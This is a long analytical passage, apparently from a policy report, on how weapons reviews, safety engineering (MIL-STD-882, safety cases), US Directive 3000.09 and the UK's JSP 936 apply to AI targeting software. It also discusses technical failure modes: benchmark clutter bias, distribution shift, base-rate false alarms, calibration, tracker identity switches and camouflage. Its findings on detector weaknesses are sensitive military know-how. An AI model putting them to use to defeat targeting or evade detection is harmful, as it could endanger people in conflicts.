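| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tracker switches from the marked vehicle to another one |
| Cause | Two similar vehicles pass behind the same building |
| Possible accident | The drone hits a civilian car and kills the people in it |
| First rating | Catastrophic and occasional (4 switches in 1,000 simulated flights), so high risk |
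| Design change | If the tracker loses the vehicle for half a second, the drone climbs away and the pilot has to mark the target again |
| Test result | No switches in 3,000 more flights, most of them simulated |
| New rating | Catastrophic and remote, so serious risk |
| Acceptance | A senior acquisition executive, after consulting the forces that will use the drone |

On the standard's example scale, "occasional" means a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 over the life of the item, which for this drone is a single flight. "Remote" means between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. A common statistical rule is that engineers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. They therefore need 3,000 flights without a failure to be that confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

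To move this hazard from serious to medium, the engineers would have to show a rate below 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million perfect flights. Nobody will run that many flights, so they would have to rely on simulation and assume that simulated streets resemble real ones closely enough.

Engineers can seldom estimate the failure rate of software directly, so the standard also rates software by how much control it has over the hazard. If software controls a potentially deadly function by itself, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If it only informs an operator's decision, they must still test it in depth, but need only analyse its requirements and architecture. The reduced analysis is sensible when the operator can notice a mistake. A program that recommends targets would probably fall in the less demanding group, although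 its mistakes can be just as deadly. Reading the code would also reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends mainly on numbers it learned in training.

### What a safety case contains

British defence projects rely heavily on safety cases, in which engineers arrange their assurance evidence into a structured argument about a specific use and environment. For the drone, the main claim might be that the risk of striking an unmarked vehicle is acceptably low on open roads in daylight. The company would set out its hazard list, design changes, test results and pilot training under this claim. It should also include the best reasons to doubt the claim and its answers to them.

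A safety case is specific to a use and an environment, so it doesn't transfer automatically to new ones. If the army wants to fly the drone in a city at night, the company has to make the case again.

Many industries express the required reliability of a protective function as a safety integrity level. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reproduce a common scale:

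| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

An accuracy figure that is good for a research paper can rate low on this scale. The test project's network found 90 of 100 vehicles. If the company used it as a safeguard to call off the attack whenever a second vehicle came close to the target, and it missed 10% of these vehicles, the safeguard would only just reach level 1. Checking several frames would help, but less than one might expect, because whatever hides a vehicle in one frame usually hides it in the next.

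### Senior review under US Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense has had a separate policy for autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

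Before development, the officials verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must keep to the time and area its operators intend, or else break off the attack or request instructions. The officials also check that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets", that the test plans are realistic and include enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look for test results instead of plans, and check that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour.

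These are much more searching questions than a researcher meets at a university or a conference. But many weapons with advanced perception software don't need a senior review:

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks any tank in an area | Yes |
| Supervised gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
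| Supervised gun on a crewed ship that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No |
| System that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| Surveillance drone without weapons | No, because the directive doesn't cover it |

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, and munitions that an operator guides manually. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

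Exempt weapons still undergo other checks. A semi-autonomous missile needs a legal review, realistic testing and safety engineering under MIL-STD-882. The directive also requires the acquisition office to ensure that officials record why a weapon is exempt. A missile seeker can therefore undergo extensive engineering without anyone at the highest level reviewing it.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies if the weapon has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. Some drones could plausibly do more than their users permit. According to Tan, Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision. Whether such a drone needs senior review may depend more on its intended use than on its code. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in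 a way that would take it outside the exemption, but the rule works only if they notice that they are doing so.

Tan describes another unclear case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The directive would treat the formation as a specific target group chosen by an operator. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking the chosen group.

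### "Always in the loop"

In the summer of 2026, a Pentagon official told reporters that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

This may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The senior review exists so that officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't use it either. A commander could exercise human judgment by deciding to send an autonomous drone into an area that contains only enemy tanks.

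The directive doesn't define the appropriate level of judgment. Tan notes that American diplomats defended this vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level varies with the situation. An operator can have an hour to consider a strike on a warehouse, but only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The flexibility is reasonable, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a weapon doesn't meet the requirement.

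The rules may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, required an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update.

### The UK's JSP 936

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, dates version 1.1 to 13 November 2024 and was still citing it after September 2025. It summarises that version's standard as "appropriate human oversight". A wider British policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" but lets the form of human involvement vary with the context.

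JSP 936 covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including both weapons and programs that sort intelligence reports, whereas Directive 3000.09 applies only if a weapon system is involved. Project teams assess ethical risks from planning until the system goes out of service, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Teams also have to show how they meet the ministry's five principles, which concern the effect on people, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for applying the policy.

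JSP 936 has no counterpart to the American list of exempt weapons, although teams can do less work on low-risk uses. It adds to the existing checks, so military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre still review new weapons under Article 36, and suppliers still have to make a safety case.

On paper, the British approach fits perception and targeting software better, because nobody has to decide first whether a program is a weapon. But it is an internal policy, which the ministry can change without a vote in Parliament. The ministry doesn't publish how many projects its officers have rejected or sent back, so it is hard to judge how strictly the policy is applied in practice.

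### Components, updates and decision-support software

A neural network that finds vehicles is a component, and weapons lawyers normally review the complete weapon. The same network could be used in a surveillance drone, a missile and a program for planning raids. The missile would get a legal review, in which the network's error rate should matter. The unarmed drone would be outside Directive 3000.09. The planning program might be outside it too, because the directive doesn't apply to "systems that are not weapon systems".

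That exclusion is open to interpretation. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services they need. A program that sends targets to a single type of missile could count as related equipment, but one that serves an entire headquarters is harder to tie to any particular weapon. Tan notes that AI agents that propose and carry out plans do not fit clearly into the directive's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right.

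Article 36 is broader because it also covers a new "means or method of warfare", a phrase each state interprets for itself. A program that changes how an army chooses its targets could plausibly be a new method even if nobody would call it a weapon.

Software updates raise a similar problem. Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Adding a new type of lorry to the list of targets might require one. Retraining the network on better images of the same lorries probably wouldn't, even if it changed every weight in the network. For smaller changes, engineers test whether critical safety features still work, preferably with automated tools. Three senior officials can't meet for every update, so the development team will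 often be the first to decide whether its own change is substantial.

A program's purpose can change without any change to its code. Assaad and Dorsey recount that Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. Lawyers who had approved a video tool would not have examined how well it chose targets. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change calls for a new review. Someone would have to report the change first, and soldiers who have found a useful new function may not think that it raises legal questions.

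### Criticism of how armies build decision-support tools

Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, dispute the assumption that military engineering will catch what earlier assessments leave out, in an article published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They accept that systems engineering works well for conventional weapons. Engineers set the requirements, including the legal ones, before designing anything, then check the system against them at each later stage. They write that armies and suppliers now often skip or shorten this work for AI decision-support tools.

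Assaad and Dorsey criticise the commercial software industry's habit of releasing unfinished products and correcting them later. Technology companies have brought this habit into military purchasing, where officials increasingly reward speed, but a mistake in a targeting program may kill someone before developers can correct it. Assaad and Dorsey also doubt that any set of test data can represent a battlefield whose population and terrain keep changing. Developers tend to improve whatever they can measure, but no simple measurement shows whether an attack is lawful.

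They think Lavender and Gospel, two of the Israeli systems used in Gaza, could both in principle pass an Article 36 review, which is their most awkward point for defenders of weapons reviews. A program that lists possible targets isn't indiscriminate by nature, and a careful officer could check every name on the list. The danger comes from producing names faster than officers can check them. A lawyer reviewing the program for its expected use would discover this danger only by asking how many names it would generate and how many people would check them.

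The article's evidence is weaker than its argument, because Assaad and Dorsey rely largely on press reports about one army and haven't examined the engineering records of the tools they criticise. Those records are mostly secret, so few outsiders could do better. Their remedy is also demanding, with legal requirements at the planning stage, tests designed for AI, reviews that continue after deployment, and no reliance on models whose reasoning nobody can examine. Applied strictly, the last condition would exclude most modern neural networks, including those that find vehicles in drone video.

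Newer evidence from the United States points in the same direction. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Pentagon officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The surveyed projects included target recognition. However, a project could neglect the guidelines without breaking a safety standard, and could still pass demanding tests.

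### Risk thresholds and the language of AI safety

In a 2025 paper, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, who also helped write *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI companies' vocabulary is weakening military engineering. They call this "safety revisionism". They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power, and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished between experts' task of estimating a risk and society's task of deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths per million people a year, close to the risks of everyday life.

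A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone has to act. Traditionally, society's tolerance for risk determines the threshold, and engineers then use a safety case to show that a system stays below it. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have mixed up these steps. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, describes using a safety case to set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Other companies propose to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the catastrophe.

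They are equally critical of general tests. An aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use, not "vehicles" in general. By the same reasoning, a language model's score on a set of puzzles is weak evidence of whether it can help identify targets. They also argue that "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, can't replace tests in the conditions that a military system will face.

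Their main American example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that examined generative AI. The two researchers say it evaluated general capabilities instead of building on established defence practice. They add that the Pentagon then created a unit for rapid experimentation, with few public details about testing. They contrast this with a warning from Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

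This criticism is most convincing for language models, which companies sell for almost any task. It is less convincing for a missile seeker, which has a stated use and which engineers still test under MIL-STD-882. The directive on autonomy still cites that standard, and the White House memorandum of June 2026 defines reliability conventionally, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". But neither document sets a number for acceptable risk. The directive has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and requires failures to be reduced only to "acceptable levels" that still allow the mission to succeed.

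The comparison with nuclear power also makes the military tradition look better than it is. Legislators and regulators took part in decisions about reactors, but the officials who accept risks under MIL-STD-882 work for the department that wants the weapon, and foreign civilians near the target have no say. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn against comparisons with the nuclear arms race, on the grounds that AI "is not a weapon itself" but a support function. A ministry could use the same description to keep a targeting program out of a weapons review.

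Defence ministries reply that they have strong reasons to want reliable weapons. A missile that hits the wrong vehicle wastes ammunition and may kill friendly soldiers. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he still wanted Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. The incentive to avoid failures is strongest when they hurt the army itself. A program that wrongly adds a civilian to a list of targets may look reliable to its users unless somebody investigates the strike afterwards.

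### US oversight in 2026

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy pushed for much faster adoption. NOTUS quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's aim of "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force". The strategy also provided for a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy rather than law.

The strategy gave the department's AI office several "pace-setting projects", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The office is now part of the organisation run by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Under the 2023 directive, whoever holds his post also oversees developmental testing and helps decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter development. Michael is therefore responsible both for speeding up military AI and for an important part of checking it. Combining these roles makes the checks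 less independent, though it could also make them better informed.

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the weapons programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office has lost staff since May 2025, when Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others did. The 2027 budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major weapons programmes and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The armed services' own testers could take over some of this work, but they report to the services that want the weapons.

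The organisations that buy and use autonomous weapons are growing. In a memo reported in July, Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By December, an internal memo had set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In another memo, Hegseth seeks to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Many of these weapons are already exempt from senior review, because an operator supervises them and they defend a base or vehicle against equipment.

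In his June memorandum, President Trump promised both speed and "rigorous oversight". He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but he also called for a test range for national security AI and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. These could eventually address some complaints about improvised evaluation, but people would still have to apply the methods, and the Pentagon's independent test office now has about half as many staff as before.

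Congress may put some of the rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which would turn the senior review in Directive 3000.09 into a legal requirement. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons and military AI would also need:

- a way for operators to supervise the system, intervene and stop it
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
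- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- testing in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts

The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be its most useful provision for perception software, because it could reveal a fault that several weapons share. Airlines have learned a great deal from near-miss reports, most of which would look trivial on their own. Records of how the software chose its targets would help investigators similarly.

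The draft bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It lists features that support an appropriate level of human judgment but does not define that level. It would also give the test office more work, while the budget request would shrink the office. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, and both houses would still have to agree on a final text.

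### The test project's first weapons review

The university group's work never goes through a weapons review. Article 36 covers the "study" of a weapon, but the duty to review falls on governments, and a civil project on tracking is not a government's study of a weapon. MIL-STD-882 and JSP 936 don't apply either, since no defence ministry is involved.

If the company adapts the network with private money, no government has to review the drone until that government considers buying or adopting it. The first review could therefore come more than two years after the group published the network, when the company already has a working drone to sell. Some governments have no known review procedure, so a drone sold only to them might never be reviewed.

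If the Pentagon pays for the work, the timing of review and approval depends on who chooses the target. A version whose pilot marks one vehicle needs safety engineering, testing and a legal review, but no senior approval. A version that selects its own vehicles needs a preliminary legal review and approval from three officials before formal development. Formal development usually begins after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and reviewed a preliminary design, so the company could already have built and flown a prototype; tests and experiments don't count as fielding.

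The third possibility is that the army buys only the software and uses it to rank vehicles in surveillance video for an officer to consider. In Britain, JSP 936 would apply. In the United States, the army could conclude that the software is not a weapon system, in which case it might help choose targets without receiving a weapons review.

When a review does take place, its quality will depend partly on the university's records. A good safety engineer would want to know where the group filmed, which vehicles and people appear in the footage, and what kinds of mistakes the network made. Nobody required the group to keep such records for a weapons engineer, and the students who labelled the images may have left years ago. The company can pay to retrain the network on its own footage and document that properly, or it can test the finished drone and treat the network's origins as unknown.

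## Technical failures in target recognition, tracking and guidance

Weapons lawyers and safety engineers rely on tests to find out how often perception software fails. Engineers routinely look for some faults, such as losing a tank in fog or following a decoy. A normal evaluation can miss others because of its test data. The images may have the same background as the training images or include far more targets than a real battlefield, and the labels may not distinguish an ambulance from any other vehicle.

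### What testers already look for

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of programs that recognise objects in radar images, sets out goals for the field, including high detection rates with few false alarms, reliable results with unfamiliar targets and sensors, and resistance to jamming and deception. Engineers would want to test for all of these even if they had never considered the ethics of weapons.

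Rules for testing military AI are recent. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that AI lacked the kind of testing policies that had guided flight testing for 70 years. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) now covers operational testing of AI, which means testing a system in realistic conditions. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Testers also keep a separate dataset that the developers never see, which must represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. Other provisions cover attempts to deceive the software, the combined results of several models, and "data drift", in which the incoming data gradually stop resembling the training data.

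The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, so it leaves out language models that might recommend targets. It also cannot ensure complete testing. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-funded information centre, on the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) state that "comprehensive testing is no longer feasible" for many AI components. The test office that issued the manual has since lost about half its staff.

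### The MSTAR benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled examples that researchers use to compare programs, and a program's accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Accuracy can mislead if a program can get the right answer from something other than the object. The best-known case comes from military radar.

Synthetic aperture radar builds detailed images of the ground from echoes that a moving aircraft collects, even at night or through cloud. In the 1990s, DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released a set of these images called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The public version shows ten kinds of military vehicle. In the standard test, researchers train a program on images taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar's angle below the horizontal) and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern neural networks correctly identify about 99% of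 the vehicles.

The training and test images also share the same clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around each vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces warnings about this to 2004, when researchers found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the clutter. A later team trained a network on clutter alone, and it still got more than 40% right, when guessing would give 10%. When another team removed the clutter from images shown to a trained classifier, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when the team hid the vehicle instead (27%).

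Shaya repeated the experiment with a modern network. Blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 pixel image left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames correctly identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a network that saw only the vehicle. Nobody outside the original project can fully explain why the backgrounds are linked to the vehicles, because the details of how the team collected the images are not public.

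Researchers still use MSTAR despite its weaknesses. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) discussed those weaknesses while comparing the programs that use it. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimated that more than half of studies in the field still relied on it, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still treats it as a key benchmark. A standard dataset makes it easy to compare methods, which conference reviewers want. But a gain in accuracy from 99.1% to 99.3% may only mean that the new network is slightly better at recognising the background, such as grass, rather than the targets.

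The Pentagon's rules should catch this fault in a finished system. Keeping the test images separate from the training images isn't enough, because both sets could come from the same field. The requirement for examples unlike the training data is more useful, if testers collect them somewhere else.

### New scenes, angles and sensors

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, which means that people use a program in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built a much larger radar dataset to study it. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, including a city, a factory and woodland. They compared ten classification methods while changing one condition at a time.

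| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy of any method |
|---|---|
| None (random division of the images) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper depression angle | 43.1% |
| Cluttered scenes instead of simple ones | 33.6% |
| Other sides of the vehicle | 29.0% |

Changing the radar's settings worsened the results modestly, while a new viewpoint or location worsened them severely. Liu and colleagues suspected that the background caused the failures in new scenes, and Shaya tested this by hiding either the background or the vehicle.

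| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, the network was more accurate with the background removed, because the background had become misleading. But even with only the vehicle visible, the network was right less than a third of the time, so the background explains only part of the failure.

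Shaya found the same problem in SARATR-X, a larger radar model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images but scored about six points higher when given only the background, a difference that the whole-image scores do not show.

Missing viewpoints can cause a more dangerous error. Armies compare radar images with a library of known vehicles, which may lack images of some vehicles from some angles. Shaya reproduced this gap by training a network on 40 vehicles at a shallow angle but only 30 of them at an angle 45° steeper. At the steeper angle, the network recognised the other ten only 9% of the time. In 89.5% of cases it mistook one of the ten for one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the steeper angle with those 30. When it had seen none of the 40 from that angle, it recognised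 the ten 22.4% of the time.

Shaya calls these misidentifications confident, but the experiment recorded only which vehicle the network chose, not the score it gave that choice. The proposed precaution takes little extra work. Operators normally know the radar's angle, so software can check whether the library has a similar view of each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst if it doesn't.

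*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), funded by the European Defence Fund, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 camera frames of soldiers, tanks and other vehicles in France and Norway. The detectors had been trained on civilian images, and the best reached an average precision of 29.3%. This measure combines precision and recall over a range of thresholds, so it is not the share of objects detected. It can also be too harsh, because a box that covered a tank but left out the gun barrel sometimes counted as a miss. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air.

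Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. A civil tracker may therefore work badly in a weapon until somebody retrains it, which gives some support to classifying it as civil. That support is limited, because the obstacle to retraining is a shortage of suitable footage, which an army can film itself.

Tests can miss distribution shift if they don't cover the conditions in which a system will be used. According to *SULAND v2* (2026), few studies of software that finds landmines on the surface test it in conditions unlike the training images, so published scores are weak evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar minefield. Defence testers are supposed to do better, but they can also miss the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon whose developers train it on landscapes from around the world but test it only in temperate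 Europe. Each time they adjust it to pass the European tests, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody will see this until it is used there.

### False alarms when targets are rare

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts. For example, suppose a drone surveys 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. If its software detects 95% of the targets and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other objects, it will produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones.

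| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The software finds 95 of the 100 targets, so its recall is 95%. It raises 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are correct, so its precision is 8.7%. The other 999 alerts are false alarms, which far outnumber the real targets because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to so many harmless objects. Statisticians call the proportion of targets among all objects the base rate.

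The problem does not show up in the accuracy figure. The software classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, which is 99.0%. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate but detect nothing.

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms and raises precision, the share of alerts that are correct, to 49%. To raise precision to 90%, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 9,500.

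Test sets often contain a much larger share of targets than the real world does, because pictures of empty fields are dull to collect and label. If the same software ran on 1,000 targets and 1,000 other objects, it would produce 950 correct alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 99%. A buyer who took this figure as a forecast for the battlefield would expect one alert in a hundred to be wrong, when in fact more than ninety would be.

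Checking each alert a second time can help a great deal. If the software did this and its errors were independent, about 90 correct alerts and 10 false ones would remain. But the errors are seldom independent, because a shed that looks like a lorry in one picture will probably look like one in the next. It is therefore usually better to use a different kind of sensor for the second check. A person can also do it, if they have the time and information to disagree with the software.

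Existing practice can detect this fault, because radar engineers have counted false alarms for decades and the US manual specifies precision as a measure. Precision has to be measured on a realistic mix of objects, which is expensive to label when targets are rare. In this example, testers would need to label 100,000 objects to include 100 targets. They can instead measure the detection and false alarm rates separately and calculate the precision for the mix they expect. The calculation is quick, but someone has to estimate how rare targets will be, and that differs between a front line and a city. A paper that reports only benchmark scores does not show that the calculation is necessary.

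### Calibration

People tend to read a detector's score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the detection is correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated if its scores can be read this way, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Precision is the share of all detections above a threshold that are correct, so it does not show whether each score is reliable as a probability.

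A change in the base rate is enough to spoil calibration. Suppose the software in the example displays "99%" beside every alert because 99% of its alerts were right on the test set, which had equal numbers of targets and other objects. On the battlefield, where targets are much rarer, fewer than 9% of the alerts are right, but the screen still shows 99%.

Changes in appearance can also leave a detector's confidence scores poorly calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that in unfamiliar conditions a detector may give high scores to wrong bounding boxes or low scores to correct ones, and that these errors can vary with the type and size of object. Correcting the scores normally requires labelled images from the new conditions, which an army entering a new area won't have.

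*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two studies of this problem in civil vehicles. In one, researchers chose a detector's score thresholds using images similar to its training data, then tested it on a different set of driving scenes. Most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, researchers corrected a detector's scores for foggy streets. The scores became more trustworthy, but the detector still located objects less accurately in the fog. Neither method guarantees how many objects a detector will miss in new conditions.

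The US manual does not name calibration among its measures, although a weapons programme can add its own. There is no technical reason to leave it out, since researchers on driverless cars measure it routinely. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) measures it under ten kinds of camera and laser-scanner corruption, each at three levels of severity. A weapon that acts on every detection scored above a threshold needs the same check, and so does a screen that shows scores to an officer.

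### Lost tracks and identity switches

A tracker can fail by losing its object or by following the wrong one. The software can usually identify a lost track because no new detection fits the predicted path. It can then search for the object, warn the operator or stop. In an identity switch, the tracker starts following another object without interruption, and its scores may be as high as before. Switches are most likely when similar objects cross paths or disappear behind the same obstacle.

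One widely used measure, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), combines the errors in a single figure:

- MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) ÷ all true object positions

Footage of 100 vehicles over 1,000 frames contains 100,000 true positions. If a tracker misses 2,000 of them, draws 1,000 false boxes and switches identity 20 times, it scores 97.0%. Without the identity switches, its score would still round to 97.0%, because the measure counts each switch only once, even if the tracker then follows the wrong vehicle for the rest of the footage.

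Because of this weakness, many researchers also report the number of switches separately, or use a measure called IDF1, which rewards a tracker for keeping the right identity over time. How much a switch matters depends on the application. A traffic survey can tolerate two grey cars exchanging identity numbers, since the total stays the same, but in a munition the same exchange moves the attack from one car to the other.

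If the tracker switches to a different vehicle, the guidance software cannot correct the mistake, because it steers towards whatever position the tracker reports. The weapon may then hit the wrong vehicle precisely. Testers who measure the distance between the impact and the tracked object would record a success, so they need to measure the distance to the vehicle that the operator originally chose.

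Safety engineers look for identity switches, as in the hazard entry for the test project's drone, but measuring how often they happen is harder. A switch cannot occur on a test range with one old tank in an empty field, so testers need several similar vehicles, obstacles and traffic that moves unpredictably. These make each flight more expensive, and measuring a rare error takes thousands of flights.

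### Errors that compound along the chain

A system can be mediocre even when its components are good. Suppose the software detects 95% of targets, labels 95% of those correctly, keeps 95% of the correctly labelled ones on an unbroken track and steers accurately to 95% of the tracked ones. It then succeeds with 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the targets. Bad weather may degrade every stage at once. If each success rate falls to 70%, the system succeeds with only 24% of the targets.

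The real figure could be even lower, because researchers often test each stage with perfect input. The vehicles in MSTAR images are centred, for example, whereas a real detector often places its box slightly off-centre. Liu and colleagues randomly shifted the vehicles in their dataset to make the test more realistic.

False alarms also look more convincing as they pass along the chain, because each stage adds detail without adding evidence. If a detector draws a box around a shed, a classifier that can choose only among ten types of vehicle will label the shed as one of them. The tracker then gives the "vehicle" a number and a history, and a ranking program may put it on a list.

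Testing the complete system would reveal many of these failures. The US manual requires testers to consider the combined results of a system's models and to evaluate the AI together with the other components and its users. A university group or supplier that provides only one stage can report only on that stage. Problems may also arise when one organisation's system uses another's output. For example, a strike planner's software might read a label that an intelligence unit's software wrote into a database months earlier. Each may have passed its own tests without anyone having tested the two together.

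### Weather, camouflage and deception

Military engineers expect rain, smoke and hidden enemies. Infrared cameras help in the dark, but their images also vary. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how the weather, time of day, location, altitude and sensor used cause large differences within and between collections of infrared drone footage.

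In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100, was 86.6 on similar pictures but 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles. The score was lowest for vehicles covered with branches and leaves (54.1), followed by netting (60.4). It was higher for special coverings that also disguise a vehicle from other sensors (75.4), probably because they leave its outline intact.

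Most of these pictures were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle remained easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another, such as a German tank from an American one. The test set was also small. Finding the vehicle at all might be the greater problem in drone images, and the study cannot show how often a detector would miss it.

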